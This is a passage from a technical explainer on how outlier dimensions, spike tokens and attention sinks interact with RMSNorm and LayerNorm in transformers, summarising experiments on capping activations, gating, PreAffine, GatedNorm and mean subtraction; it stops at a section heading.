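The small gain also lets the length of the norm's output vary. With equal gains, RMSNorm gives every vector the same length, so a larger outlier would only take a bigger share of it. The appendix to their paper proves a bound for the case of unequal gains. Let r be the size of the outlier divided by the length of the whole vector, let G be the largest gain, and suppose the outlier's gain is at most κ times G. Then

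root mean square of the output ≤ G √(1 − r² + κ²r²)

The proof splits the vector's squared length after the division into a fraction r² from the outlier and 1 − r² from the other coordinates. The gain multiplies the first part by at most κ²G² and the second by at most G². In the example, r is 0.95 and the bound is 0.30, which the output reaches because all the other gains are equal. The bound falls as the outlier grows. A model could therefore control the length of the norm's output in this way, but experiments are needed to determine whether trained models benefit from doing so.

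Outlier coordinates have unusually large gains in BERT, which uses post-norm. Under post-norm, the output of the norm is the residual stream itself, so a large gain or bias creates the outlier. Under pre-norm, the gain acts only on the copy that a layer reads, so a small gain can shrink an outlier in that copy while leaving it unchanged in the stream. When Kovaleva and colleagues zeroed the outlier gains in BERT, they removed both the outlier's direct contribution to the next layer and its effect on the scales computed by later norms, so their result can't show which of the two mattered.

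The idea that an outlier can control a norm was applied to image generators before language models. *Analyzing and Improving the Image Quality of StyleGAN* (2019) examined a generator whose pictures contained blobs that looked like water droplets. The generator normalized each feature map (a grid of activations for one feature) separately, which erased information about the features' relative strengths. A small, intense spike could dominate a map's statistics and so set the signal strength in the rest of the map. The droplets disappeared when the researchers removed the normalization step.

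### Capping the outliers during training

If outliers do something useful, preventing them should raise the loss. Qiu and colleagues trained two-billion-parameter models on 120 billion tokens and capped every value in the residual stream at a fixed maximum. They did this with ordinary attention and with gated attention, which multiplies the attention layer's output by learned factors between 0 and 1. Gated attention greatly reduces attention sinks and spike tokens, leaving outlier dimensions as the main extreme values.

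| Attention | Cap | Largest activation | Final loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | none | 6,000 | 1.964 |
| Ordinary | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1.970 |
| Ordinary | 100 or 10 | – | training diverged |
| Gated | none | 2,800 | 1.957 |
| Gated | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1.958 |
| Gated | 10 | 10 | 1.960 |

The most dramatic result, the divergence at a cap of 100, probably has little to do with outlier dimensions. The cap also clips spike tokens, and once gated attention has reduced those, training doesn't diverge even at a cap of 10. Qiu and colleagues likewise conclude that the instability comes mainly from disrupted attention.

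The rows with gated attention come closer to isolating the outlier dimensions. In these rows, a cap of 10 raises the loss by 0.003, or about 0.3 percent in perplexity. In the worked example, this cap would reduce the scale from 3.28 to 1.01, removing nearly all the rescaling. Qiu and colleagues give one final loss for each configuration, so a difference this small could be partly chance.

However, the capped model may still be able to rescale by spreading its outlier over many coordinates. The norm depends on the length of the whole vector, and 400 coordinates of size 10 add as much to that length as one of size 200. If the model does this, the experiment underestimates how much rescaling helps.

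A gentler way to limit outliers is to change the MLP layers, where most of them originate. Many current models use SwiGLU, an MLP layer that multiplies two projections of its input after passing one through a function with no upper limit. The older GLU uses a sigmoid instead, which can't exceed 1. With ordinary attention, switching to GLU reduced the largest activation from 6,000 to 1,300 and raised the loss by 0.011. With gated attention, GLU had a slightly lower loss than SwiGLU (1.955 against 1.957). Qiu and colleagues take this as evidence that SwiGLU usually does better because it can produce outliers. But adding a gate to the attention layers was enough to reverse the ranking, so the outliers that mattered may again have been those on spike tokens.

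They also replaced the norms with Dynamic Tanh (DyT), which squashes each coordinate separately, so no coordinate can shrink another. The outliers nearly vanished and the loss rose, but this swap also removes everything else a norm does.

### Two substitutes for the outlier

If the outlier serves to rescale, a model that can rescale by other means should depend less on it. Qiu and colleagues built two alternative rescaling mechanisms.

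PreAffine multiplies the stream by a learned vector before the norm:

output = RMSNorm(λ ⊙ x)

The learned vector λ multiplies each coordinate before the norm. In one trained model, its entry for one coordinate reached 7.19, while that coordinate's gain after the norm was only 0.06. With an entry of 7.19, a coordinate of size 28 enters the norm as about 200, so the residual stream no longer needs to contain the large value. The model still amplified a coordinate before the norm and shrank it afterwards, but it used learned parameters to amplify it.

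PreAffine expands what an RMSNorm model can compute only to the extent that λ differs between norms. If every norm had the same λ, multiplying each layer's output weights by λ instead would give an ordinary RMSNorm model that computes the same function, with the outlier back in the residual stream. Some of PreAffine's benefit may therefore come from making the same function easier to learn.

GatedNorm puts a gate after the norm. It passes the normalized vector through two small matrices, with 16 dimensions in between, and uses a sigmoid to turn the result into a factor between 0 and 1 for each coordinate. It then multiplies each coordinate by its factor. Like an outlier, the gate can only shrink the norm's output, but it can do so without any large values. In the two-billion-parameter model, it adds 3.7 million parameters, about 0.2 percent of the total, and takes about 5 percent more time.

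The next table compares the two with a model that has only gated attention. The larger models are mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their MLP weights for each token. The 7B model trained on 1.2 trillion tokens and the 24B model on 500 billion. Each benchmark score is an average over 11 tests of knowledge, science, mathematics, programming and multilingual ability.

| | Gated attention alone | With PreAffine | With GatedNorm |
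|---|---|---|---|
| Largest activation, 2B | 2,800 | 640 | 430 |
| Final loss, 2B | 1.957 | 1.954 | 1.951 |
| Benchmark average, 7B | 41.7 | 42.9 | 43.1 |
| Benchmark average, 24B | 52.7 | 53.0 | 54.8 |
| Same, with 4-bit weights and activations | 50.9 | 49.8 | 53.4 |

Both substitutes made the outliers smaller without raising the loss, as the hypothesis predicts. How the outliers changed during training also fits the hypothesis. With PreAffine, outliers in the 24B model surged during the first tenth of training and then subsided, perhaps because λ needed time to grow. Outliers did not surge with GatedNorm.

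With PreAffine, the score dropped 3.2 points at 4-bit precision, a larger drop than without it, because the large values still arise inside the norm. With GatedNorm, the score dropped 1.4 points.

The better benchmark scores are weaker evidence for the hypothesis than the smaller outliers are. More than a third of GatedNorm's gain at 24B comes from a single mathematics test, on which the score rose from 53.9 to 62.7. Without that test, the average gain is 1.4 points instead of 2.1. More importantly, GatedNorm can scale each coordinate by a different factor, while an outlier shrinks all the others by the same factor. Qiu and colleagues also tried a gate with one factor for the whole vector, which is closer to what an outlier does. It reduced the outliers about as much as GatedNorm did, but the loss stayed close to that of the model without a gate. Uniform rescaling therefore seems to explain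 the smaller outliers, while the model's improvement seems to come from having a separate factor for each coordinate.

Other developers have had less success with gates. In Yandex's work on *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026), an 80-billion-parameter language model, a gated RMSNorm lowered activation magnitudes, but outliers remained and training ran about 5 percent slower. The team adopted a training penalty on large activations instead.

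### A steady outlier makes the norm more linear

Outlier dimensions are large for nearly all tokens. If an outlier is also nearly the same size for all of them, the scale stays nearly constant and the norm becomes more linear for the other coordinates. This is an inference from the formula; Qiu and colleagues do not report it.

Write a for the outlier and c for the vector of all the other coordinates. The scale is

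σ = √((a² + ‖c‖²) / d)

When a is much larger than ‖c‖, changes in c barely affect σ. A small percentage change in ‖c‖ changes σ by only 1 − r² times that percentage. This factor is 0.09 in the worked example, so increasing ‖c‖ by 10 percent raises σ by about 1 percent.

The same is true of larger changes. Without an outlier, doubling every coordinate would leave the output unchanged. With an outlier fixed at 200, doubling the other coordinates raises the scale by only 13 percent, so their outputs become 1.77 times as large, compared with exactly twice as large in a linear layer.

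*Shallow Encoding Emits Deep Memories* (2026) proves a similar statement about a type of recurrent attention head that normalizes its output. If one component of the output dominates, RMSNorm returns approximately a fixed direction plus the remaining content divided by the length of the dominant component. The error grows with the square of the ratio between the two lengths. In the worked example, this ratio is 0.32, and the approximation gives 0.32 for the ordinary coordinates instead of 0.30.

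A steady outlier would therefore preserve information about the length of the other dimensions, which normalization normally discards. "Analyzing and Improving the Image Quality of StyleGAN" suggests a similar explanation for the spikes in StyleGAN's feature maps.

The norm remains strongly nonlinear in the outlier. If the outlier falls from 200 to 100 for some token, every other coordinate grows by 77 percent in the output. Freezing the scale while ablating a component should therefore give a good estimate of the ablation's effect if the component doesn't write to the outlier coordinate, but the estimate may be very poor if it does.

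An outlier whose size varies between tokens can adjust the strength of the rest of the signal from token to token. If its size is constant, it only makes LayerNorm's division closer to division by a constant, and the gain could produce a constant reduction without it. Measuring how much the outlier's size varies relative to the length of the rest of the vector would show which case applies to a given model.

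### Whether models need their outliers

Removing an outlier from a trained model will damage it, whether or not the outlier was ever useful, because the weights have adapted to the smaller values it produces in the other coordinates. In the worked example, removing it would lower the scale that LayerNorm divides by from 3.28 to 1, and every other coordinate would reach the next layer more than three times too large.

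Kovaleva and colleagues found that BERT-base depends on its two outlier coordinates, but that a short period of fine-tuning can make up for most of their loss. When they zeroed both coordinates after fine-tuning the model on language tasks, its scores fell by 9 to 44 points. Zeroing them before fine-tuning instead lowered the final scores by only 0.7 to 2.9 points.

The title of Qiu and colleagues' paper calls outlier-driven rescaling "essential for transformer training". The main evidence against this comes from He and colleagues. They measured outliers by kurtosis, which in their version is 1 if all coordinates have the same typical size and equals the number of coordinates if a single one dominates. The worked example scores about 3,370 out of a possible 4,096. They then designed a transformer without norms on the residual stream. It multiplies each layer's output by a factor below 1 and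 normalizes the queries and keys to keep attention stable.

With seven billion parameters and six billion training tokens, a standard pre-norm model reached an average kurtosis of over 600, while the model without norms stayed below 10 and matched its loss. At 1.2 billion parameters, their losses stayed close over 90 billion tokens. A transformer can therefore train well without using outliers to rescale the residual stream. It may still need rescaling somewhere, since training became unstable when He and colleagues left out the step that controls the attention scores. This agrees with the finding that gated attention did most to stabilize the capped models.

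Outliers can also become much smaller in a model that keeps its normalization layers. He and colleagues trained a model of 125 million parameters with SOAP, an alternative to Adam, the optimizer used to train most language models. Adam sets a separate step size for every weight, and SOAP does the same after rotating the weights into other coordinates. Switching from Adam to SOAP reduced kurtosis from 61 to 5 and perplexity from 15.40 to 14.80. SOAP generally learns faster than Adam, so the lower perplexity doesn't show that outliers are harmful.

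Rescaling can continue even when kurtosis is low. Kurtosis measures whether the residual stream's length is concentrated in a few coordinates, but LayerNorm's scale factor depends only on the length. A long vector spread over all the coordinates would shrink everything else as much as a single outlier of the same length, as long as the weights after LayerNorm ignored its direction.

In an earlier experiment, described in *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023) trained a model with a fixed random rotation between its layers and the residual stream. The stream no longer had outlier coordinates, and the loss was essentially unchanged. But in the coordinates that the layers used, the same vectors had outliers as extreme as ever. The rotation had spread the long direction across many coordinates without removing it. They suspected that Adam causes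 outliers to line up with single coordinates, because it treats each weight separately. A LessWrong post, *adam optimizer causes privileged basis in transformer*, supports this. In a model with 12 million parameters, the alignment disappeared when plain gradient descent replaced Adam. Neither result explains why a model would have a long, nearly constant direction at all.

*Outliers Dimensions that Disrupt Transformers Are Driven by Frequency* (2022) looks for the origin of outliers in the training data, where a few tokens are extremely common and most are rare. It found outliers in language and vision transformers but not in protein and audio models, and attributes their absence to the much smaller vocabularies of those models. Work by He and colleagues connects outliers with the tendency of all tokens' vectors to become alike. In one of their models, the layer with the highest kurtosis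 was also the one where the tokens were most similar, with an average correlation above 0.8 at its peak. A shared outlier is enough to produce such similarity. Two otherwise unrelated tokens that share the outlier of 200 have a cosine similarity of 0.91. The outlier could therefore cause the similarity, or Adam could be concentrating an existing similarity in one coordinate.

Qiu and colleagues say they did not investigate why rescaling helps. It may help only during training. The norm's derivative is proportional to 1/σ, so an outlier that triples σ cuts the gradient flowing back through the norm to a third, unless the following weights grow to compensate. Chen, Lin and Yao (2026) tested this idea for spike tokens in *Attention Sinks Induce Gradient Sinks*. They left the model's forward computation unchanged and weakened only the gradients that flow back through the value vectors in attention.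 The extreme activations on the first token became much smaller, though the token still attracted a large share of attention. The large values on spike tokens therefore seem to be partly a response to training gradients. A similar experiment would show whether the same is true of outlier dimensions.

Effects confined to training can be as large as those in the capping experiments. In *Negligible in Size, Significant in Effect*, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) removed the gains from a pre-norm model with 120 million parameters. The model could still compute the same functions without them, but its final loss was 0.028 higher at the same learning rate and 0.015 higher after they retuned it. The cap of 10 raised the loss of the model with gated attention by only 0.003, so this increase doesn't necessarily mean that the finished model uses its outliers to compute anything.

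## Tokens with extreme activations and where attention goes

Outlier dimensions are large for nearly every token. Spike tokens are much rarer, but their largest activations are often in the thousands. A spike token is usually the first token, though sometimes it is a period or a newline. Spike tokens tend to be attention sinks too. *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (Sun, Canziani and colleagues, 2026) found that spikes lead to sinks through normalization in Llama and Qwen models.

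### How an early layer makes a spike

In Llama 2 7B, the second MLP layer writes the extreme values into the residual stream. They stay almost unchanged through most of the model, because later layers add values to the same coordinates that are typically a hundred to a thousand times smaller. Near the end, another MLP layer cancels the extreme values by adding values of about the same size with the opposite sign.

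These MLP layers multiply two projections of their input, so their output can grow with the square of the input. For the coordinates that spike, Sun and colleagues found that the output is approximately

λ(s · n)²

where n is the normalized input, s is a fixed direction of length 1, and λ is an unusually large number specific to the coordinate. The direction s is nearly the same for all the spiking coordinates, so they spike together and in nearly fixed proportions. Llama 2 7B has 4,096 dimensions, so n has length 64 if we ignore the gain. A token with a cosine of 1/64 to s, which is typical of a random vector, gets an output of λ. A token with a cosine of 0.5 gets 1,024 times as much.

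The first token reliably points toward s because it can attend only to itself. Its attention weight is always 1, so each attention layer multiplies its normalized vector by the same matrix in every text. In all seven models tested, at least 98 percent of vocabulary items became spike tokens when placed first, but rarely did at later positions. Periods and newlines attend mainly to themselves in the early layers, which has a similar effect.

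Shi, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *A Single Layer to Explain Them All*, also found that spikes arise in a single layer, the seventh in Qwen3-4B. They report that the norm before the MLP contributes. Its division step alone would give every token's vector the same length, but its largest gains fall on coordinates where the first token has large activations, so that token's vector enters the MLP longer than the others.

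This type of MLP makes spikes larger but isn't necessary for them. Sun and colleagues trained a model with a single linear layer in place of each MLP, and its largest activation was 688. In a model with only attention layers, the largest was 637. In both models, the spikes grew gradually over several layers.

### How different tokens become the same vector

Suppose two spike tokens have the vectors (1000, 3, −2, 1) and (1000, −1, 4, 2). Apart from the first coordinate, they have little in common: the cosine between (3, −2, 1) and (−1, 4, 2) is −0.52. RMSNorm divides both vectors by about 500, which gives

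(2, 0.006, −0.004, 0.002) and (2, −0.002, 0.008, 0.004)

The cosine between these is 0.99997. The norm limits the huge coordinate to 2, the largest value possible in four dimensions, and shrinks the differences between the tokens to almost nothing. A coordinate of 10,000 instead of 1,000 would give nearly the same result, so once a spike is large enough, making it larger has little effect on the layers that take the norm's output as input. In Llama 2 7B, the cosine between different spike tokens is close to 1 from the second MLP layer on.

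An attention head's key for a spike token depends only on the few rows of the key matrix that correspond to the spiking coordinates. The keys of all spike tokens therefore lie in a one- or two-dimensional subspace of the head's key space, which has 128 dimensions in Llama 2 7B, and they hardly change from text to text. In heads with an attention sink, ordinary queries are closer to these keys than to the keys of ordinary tokens, so the spike token gets the highest score by default. In other heads, the queries are closer to ordinary keys, and attention depends on content.

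### What a head gains from a default

A head's attention weights must sum to one, even if no token is relevant. In that case, the head can put its attention on a token whose value vector is small and so add almost nothing to the residual stream. *Attention Sink in Transformers* (Su, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of more than 200 studies, describes the sum-to-one constraint as a widely discussed explanation for attention sinks.

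For example, suppose a head attends to 100 ordinary tokens, each with a score of 0. Without a sink, it gives each token 1 percent of its attention and writes the average of their value vectors. Adding a sink with a score of 8 and a value vector of zero leaves 3 percent of the attention for the ordinary tokens, so the head writes 3 percent of that average. If one ordinary token matches the query and scores 12, it gets 98 percent of the attention. The sink therefore keeps the head's output small until a token matches the query. Qiu and colleagues compare this to an outlier dimension, since in both cases one large number increases a denominator and shrinks everything else.

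Li (2026), in *Transient Reserves, Sink Dampers, and the Failure of Eigenvalue Reasoning*, observed this switching in induction heads, which continue repeated text. On ordinary text, three of GPT-2's induction heads gave 79 to 97 percent of their attention to the first token. When a random sequence was followed by a copy of itself, induction heads processing the copy gave 84 to 93 percent of their attention to the tokens needed to continue it.

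If sinks work as switches, a model with a better switch should need them less. Sun and colleagues tested this by training Llama-style models with seven billion parameters from scratch on 100 billion tokens. They measured the sink ratio, the share of heads in which one token in the first half of a 64-token text receives more than 30 percent of the attention on average. The ratio was 46.0 percent in the standard model. Gates that scaled the attention output according to the current token's vector lowered it to 4.5 percent and reduced the largest activation from 3,818 to 202, with almost no change in perplexity. Gates with the same setting for every input left the ratio at 42.2 percent, so the reduction seems to depend on adapting to the context. *Attention Sinks as Spectral Spikes* (2026) reports a similar effect in a much smaller model, Pythia 410M, where gating weakened the sinks and reduced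 the largest coordinate from 643 to 157.

### Sinks without spikes

Gating attention removes the reason for a sink and also shrinks the spikes. Sun and colleagues tested whether sinks depend on spikes by changing the normalization and leaving attention ungated.

| Normalization | Largest activation | Sink ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-norm | 3,818 | 46.0% |
| Sandwich norm | 520 | 44.7% |
| Sandwich norm, query-key variant | 92 | 42.0% |
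| Dynamic Tanh (DyT) | 153 | 61.0% |

Sandwich norm is the same layout as Peri-LN. Its extra norm on each layer's output limits how much one layer can add to the residual stream. In the query-key variant, the only input normalization is on the queries and keys. Perplexity was between 9.8 and 10.1 in all four models.

The sandwich norm result is weaker evidence than it looks, because a spike of 520 may still be large enough to make different tokens nearly identical. If the other 4,095 coordinates are about 1 in size and unrelated between tokens, two tokens with the same spike have a cosine similarity of 0.985. The sinks in this model could therefore arise the same way as in the standard model.

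For the query-key variant, Sun and colleagues conclude that spikes mainly serve to influence queries and keys. But the spikes may have disappeared for another reason. The values in this model come from the unnormalized stream, so a coordinate in the thousands would reach them at full size and could disrupt everything the head writes. Training might avoid such spikes even if they were useful for the keys.

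Normalization explains why sinks usually occur with spikes, but sinks can form without it, as the DyT model shows most clearly. DyT acts on each coordinate separately, so a spike in one can't shrink the others and erase the differences between tokens. Yet this model has the highest sink ratio of the four. Its heads still attend to the first token by default, though Sun and colleagues don't explain how the heads identify it.

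Large spikes can also occur with few sinks. When Sun and colleagues computed the training loss only at positions 1,024 to 4,096, the sink ratio fell to 13.0 percent, while the largest activation rose to 38,470. They take this as evidence that sinks mainly help heads ignore distant tokens when nearby ones are enough for the prediction. But they measured the sink ratio on texts of 64 tokens, and this model had never been trained to make predictions at such early positions. The low ratio may not describe its attention at the positions where it was trained.

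Changes to ordinary training also moved the largest activation and the sink ratio in opposite directions. With 200 billion training tokens instead of 100 billion, the largest activation fell to 1,848 and the sink ratio rose to 63.3 percent. Without weight decay, the largest activation rose to 12,275 and the sink ratio fell to 33.8 percent.

### Removing spikes from trained models

A model trained with spikes may still depend on them. Li fixed the three coordinates with the largest spikes at zero or at their median after every layer. In Llama 3 8B, the average attention to the first token fell from 67.5 to 4.9 percent, and the freed attention spread widely instead of moving to another default token. The loss rose from 3.2 to 14.1, which is worse than the loss of 11.8 from giving every token in the vocabulary the same probability.

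In GPT-2 and Pythia 410M, by contrast, the same intervention left the sinks in place. Attention to the first token rose from 54.7 to 55.0 percent in GPT-2 and from 64.0 to 71.3 percent in Pythia, although the loss more than doubled in both. Li notes that these two models use LayerNorm while Llama 3 uses RMSNorm, but also that they encode token positions differently. The type of norm alone is unlikely to explain the different results, since LayerNorm also makes spike tokens nearly identical. It would map both vectors in the earlier example to roughly (1.73, −0.58, −0.58, −0.58). The results come from only eight text sequences. The intervention also fixes a coordinate for every token, so it removes any outlier dimension there along with the spikes.

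A more precise intervention in an RMSNorm model removed only part of the sink. *Massive Activation Gating Channel in Large Language Models* (2026) identifies a single coordinate that controls whether the first token in Llama 3.2 1B gets a spike. Lowering its value from 8.81 to −7.5 or below, just before the MLP layer that creates the spike, eliminated the spike. The first token's share of attention in the next layer fell from 89 to about 46 percent, which is still a strong sink. The heads must therefore also use some other signal to identify the first token.

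Shi and colleagues nevertheless argue that sinks result from spike tokens becoming nearly identical, not from the softmax. Their own measurements make this hard to accept as a full explanation. In Qwen3-4B, the sink is already visible in the seventh layer's attention, before that layer's MLP creates the spike. They reply that the first token's direction is already rigid by then. That is possible, but it would mean the spike strengthens an existing sink.

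They also tested how much a trained model depends on the sink by zeroing coordinates of the first token's vector before each later attention layer, starting with those that had the largest gains. Zeroing a tenth of the coordinates raised the average score on five benchmarks from 64.4 to 64.9, while zeroing all of them lowered it to 37.9. They conclude that weakening the sink is better than eliminating it. But the model scored 62.2 when they fine-tuned it with every coordinate zeroed, so most of the damage came from making the change without letting the model adapt.

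### Why training produces spikes

In a trained model, spikes help create attention sinks. During training, sinks may also help create spikes. Chen and colleagues, whose experiment weakened spikes by changing only the gradients, start from the fact that attention weights also scale the gradients passed backward. The gradient for a token's value vector is a sum over all the tokens that attend to it, weighted by attention, so a sink collects gradients from most of the text. In the models they examined, the gradient at the first token's normalized vector was typically 10 to 100 times the average for other early tokens.

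A spike raises the scale, which shrinks this gradient before it reaches the residual stream. On this account, spikes develop because the sink would otherwise send too large a gradient to earlier layers. Chen and colleagues also tried a version of their method that shrinks small value vectors in the forward computation. It reduced the first token's gradient from about 40 times the average to 5.6 times. The spikes shrank, as predicted, and the sinks stayed strong.

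In *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation*, McClendon, Gallego-Feliciano and Saravanos (2026) tested this account on a 51-million-parameter model. They removed the sink token's large coordinates one at a time and found that the gradient multiplied by the scale stayed nearly constant. How much the gradient shrinks therefore depends on the token's total length rather than any single coordinate. This follows almost directly from the formula for the derivative, so it is little evidence about whether training produces spikes in order to shrink the gradient.

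In their experiments, weight decay limited the size of spikes. When they resumed training from a point near the peak, the typical size of the sink token's coordinates kept growing without weight decay but shrank with it, even at a constant learning rate. Across training runs, the peak size of the largest activation was roughly proportional to one over the square root of the weight decay, so four times as much decay roughly halved the peak. This agrees with the much larger spikes that Sun and colleagues found without weight decay. A spike's size seems to depend more on the balance between growth and weight decay during training than on what size is useful to later layers, since those layers receive almost the same vector once the spike is large.

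Adam's gradient scaling prevents weight decay from eliminating spikes. The gradients that maintain the large coordinates are weak compared with the decay, but Adam divides each weight's gradient by its recent typical size, so a small, steady gradient can produce a step large enough to counteract the decay.

Chance largely determines which coordinates spike. Three copies of Pythia 410M trained with different random seeds had no coordinate in common among their three largest. In the standard copy, the eventual top three were already the largest by about step 4,000 of 143,000. Between step 16,000 and the end, their share of the sink token's squared length grew from 55 to 99 percent, while other large coordinates shrank. McClendon and colleagues could not explain why only some coordinates stayed large.

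At step 16,000, removing those three coordinates together lowered attention to the sink by only 8 percentage points. Li fixed the same three in the finished model without weakening its sink. Spikes therefore seem to contribute little to the sink in this model, even late in training, when they make up nearly all of the token's length.

### Whether the outliers are essential

Sun and colleagues conclude that a model can do without either spikes or sinks and still model language just as well. Qiu and colleagues claim that training needs outliers for rescaling. The two papers mostly study different outliers, so these claims conflict less than they appear to. Sun and colleagues study extreme values on a few tokens, while Qiu and colleagues focus on outlier dimensions.

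The two kinds of outlier can occupy the same coordinate. In Qwen3-235B, coordinate 1,423 exceeds 1,000 on the first token and is also unusually large on most other tokens. However, when Qiu and colleagues replaced softmax attention with linear attention, which doesn't force weights to sum to one, the spikes disappeared but the outlier dimensions remained. Qwen3-Next, which has gated attention, still has a clear outlier dimension even though its largest activation is only 38.5.

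Sun and colleagues report only the largest activation, so we can't tell from their figures whether their models lost their outlier dimensions. Even the lowest value in the table, 92, is more than twice the largest in Qwen3-Next. All their models except the one with DyT may have kept outlier dimensions that rescale the rest of the stream.

The two papers largely agree about attention. Both found that gating removes most of the sinks and spikes without making the model worse. Models seem to need a way to reduce the output of attention heads, which either a sink or a gate can provide. The papers conflict over DyT, which raised the loss considerably in Qiu and colleagues' experiments but left perplexity almost unchanged in Sun and colleagues' experiments.

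## Does subtracting the mean matter?

LayerNorm and RMSNorm both divide by a scale, so either can make spike tokens nearly identical or let an entropy neuron shrink the logits. Only LayerNorm also subtracts the mean. If that subtraction does little, findings about GPT-2 are more likely to hold for recent models that use RMSNorm. The neighbouring weights can do the subtraction instead, but a separate step might still help attention heads or make a model easier to train.

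### Attending to every token equally

Brody and colleagues give the main argument that mean subtraction has a function. After the subtraction, every key is orthogonal to the all-ones direction, so a query along that direction has a dot product of zero with every key. The softmax then gives each of the n tokens 1/n of the attention, and the head outputs a plain average, which is useful for counting. For the sequence a, a, b, b, b, c, c, the average contains the three token types in the proportions 2/7, 3/7 and 2/7, and later weights only have to pick the largest.

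They tested this on the "majority" task, naming the most frequent token type in a sequence. Each sequence had 50 tokens of up to 20 types. The model had one layer, one attention head, 8 dimensions and 584 learned parameters. They trained it from ten random seeds with LayerNorm and from ten with a variant that skips mean subtraction. Both versions learned the task, but the variant needed three times as many steps. With LayerNorm, the queries turned towards the all-ones direction during training.

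The queries' turn toward the all-ones direction is weaker evidence than it looks. Once the keys have zero mean, a query's component along that direction doesn't affect the attention scores, so a query that points exactly that way is equivalent to a zero query, which makes the head attend uniformly. A head without mean subtraction can also attend uniformly by making its query zero. Training doesn't reward a longer all-ones component, so the smaller angle may only mean that the rest of the query had become small by comparison.

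The difference in learning speed is a firmer result, but its cause is uncertain. Brody and colleagues describe the variant as having x instead of x − μ in the numerator. If the variant still divided by the standard deviation, it also made vectors with a large mean longer than the others, and this difference in length could itself have slowed learning.

Brody and colleagues suspect that larger models find other ways to compute a majority. Width also changes how much of a vector is removed by subtracting the mean. In a random d-dimensional vector, the all-ones direction accounts for 1/d of the squared length on average, which is 12.5 percent in 8 dimensions and 0.02 percent in 4,096.

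### How much there is to subtract

Gupta and colleagues measured the angle between the residual stream and the all-ones direction before each norm in seven trained models, using a million tokens of Wikipedia text. An angle of 90 degrees means the vector's mean is zero. The last two columns of the table are estimates based on these measured angles and the models' widths.

| Model | Norm | Average angle | Spread (standard deviation) | Share of squared length along all-ones | Share for a random vector |
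|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | LayerNorm | 101.5° | 3.2° | 4.2% | 0.06% |
| GPT-Neo 1.3B | LayerNorm | 89.6° | 1.8° | 0.11% | 0.05% |
| Pythia 1.4B | LayerNorm | 89.9° | 1.8° | 0.10% | 0.05% |
| GPT-J 6B | LayerNorm | 88.7° | 1.7° | 0.13% | 0.02% |
| Pythia 6.9B | LayerNorm | 89.3° | 1.6° | 0.09% | 0.02% |
| Llama 2 7B | RMSNorm | 89.5° | 0.15° | 0.009% | 0.02% |
| Llama 3 8B | RMSNorm | 90.0° | 0.15° | 0.0007% | 0.02% |

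Gupta and colleagues conclude that mean subtraction is redundant, because six of the seven models have almost no mean to subtract. An average angle near 90 degrees isn't enough to show this. If half the tokens were at 80 degrees to the all-ones direction and half at 100, the average would be exactly 90, but 3 percent of the squared length would lie along that direction. The estimates in the table therefore include the spread in angles, which accounts for most of the share in GPT-Neo, GPT-J and the Pythia models. The shares in these models are two to six times those of random vectors but still tiny. A few layers could also have a larger mean, since the angles are averaged over all layers.

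GPT-2 XL is the exception, with an average angle of 101.5 degrees. This corresponds to a mean of about −0.2 times the root mean square of the entries, which puts about 4 percent of the squared length along the all-ones direction, more than 60 times as much as in a random vector. Subtracting the mean lowers the scale by only 2 percent, but it also removes an all-ones component about a fifth as long as the whole vector, which the next layer would otherwise receive.

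Gupta and colleagues don't explain this mean, and it may be a by-product of training. Adding a multiple of **1** to the stream changes no LayerNorm's output, so gradients passing back through the norms never push the mean up or down. But Adam rescales each weight's gradient separately, and the rescaled steps can add up to a shift in the mean that nothing in the loss would correct.

For the same reason, the other four LayerNorm models provide little evidence about whether the direction could be useful. A model trained with mean subtraction can't use anything stored there, so training doesn't favor storing anything there.

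The two Llama models are a better test because RMSNorm doesn't remove the component along the all-ones direction, so later layers can still use it. Their hidden vectors have an even smaller share of their length along this direction than random vectors do, so adding mean subtraction would barely change the norm's output. However, a small component can still matter if the next weights amplify it, and Gupta and colleagues measured only angles. Removing the mean from Llama's residual stream and measuring the loss would be a more direct test.

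### The gain tilts the missing direction

Right after the division, LayerNorm's output is exactly orthogonal to the all-ones direction, but the gain and bias then change the angle between them. In GPT-2 XL, that angle averages 89.95 degrees after the full LayerNorm, with a spread of 1.3 degrees.

A weighted sum of the outputs is still the same for every input. Dividing each output by its gain gives values that add up to a constant that depends on the bias, because the mean subtraction makes the values add up to zero before the gain and bias are applied. The earlier worked example had a gain of (1, 2, 0.5, 1) and a bias of (0, 0.1, 0.1, 0), and the output was (1.4, 0.5, 0, −1.4). Dividing by the gains gives (1.4, 0.25, 0, −1.4), which adds up to 0.25. An input that becomes (1, 1, −1, −1) after the division step gives the output (1, 2.1, −0.4, −1). Dividing by the gains gives (1, 1.05, −0.8,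 −1), which also adds up to 0.25.

LayerNorm's output therefore never varies along the direction whose entries are one over the gains. In *Dead Directions*, Shirodkar (2026) proves this for any inputs and any ε, provided no gain is zero. RMSNorm has no such direction, and its outputs vary in every direction if its inputs point equally often in every direction.

In *Algebraic Dead Directions in LayerNorm Transformers*, Shirodkar and Narayanan (2026) checked the prediction in nine LayerNorm models and five RMSNorm models. They recorded the final norm's outputs and found the direction in which these varied least. In randomly initialized LayerNorm models, the cosine between this direction and the predicted one was at least 0.9999. This mostly confirms the algebra, since the gains normally start at one, which makes the predicted direction the all-ones direction. In the RMSNorm models, the cosine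 was at most 0.10.

The gain tilts the least-varying direction away from the all-ones direction by very different amounts in different trained models. In Pythia 1B, the cosine between the two directions fell from 1.000 at the start of training to 0.991 at the end. In two image models, the cosine for the predicted direction was only 0.56 (DINOv2-base) and 0.007 (ViT-B/16). A few gains close to zero can cause a tilt this large because the smallest gains have the largest inverses.

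Shirodkar and Narayanan call this a dead direction, though Shirodkar's theoretical paper reserves the term for something stricter. They also report that training creates other directions along which their measure is about a thousand times smaller. In Pythia 70M, for example, it is 0.002 along one direction and 2.4 along the predicted one. But the variance along the predicted direction is exactly zero, so no direction can vary less. The 2.4 must come from the constant that the bias adds, which their measure includes.

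The tilt changes the uniform-attention argument slightly, because a query now has to point along the inverse gains instead of the all-ones direction. Every key then gets the same score, possibly nonzero because of the bias, so the softmax still spreads attention evenly. The measurements above come from the final norm, so they don't show how far the gains tilt the direction in the norms before attention.

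### Turning a LayerNorm model into an RMSNorm model

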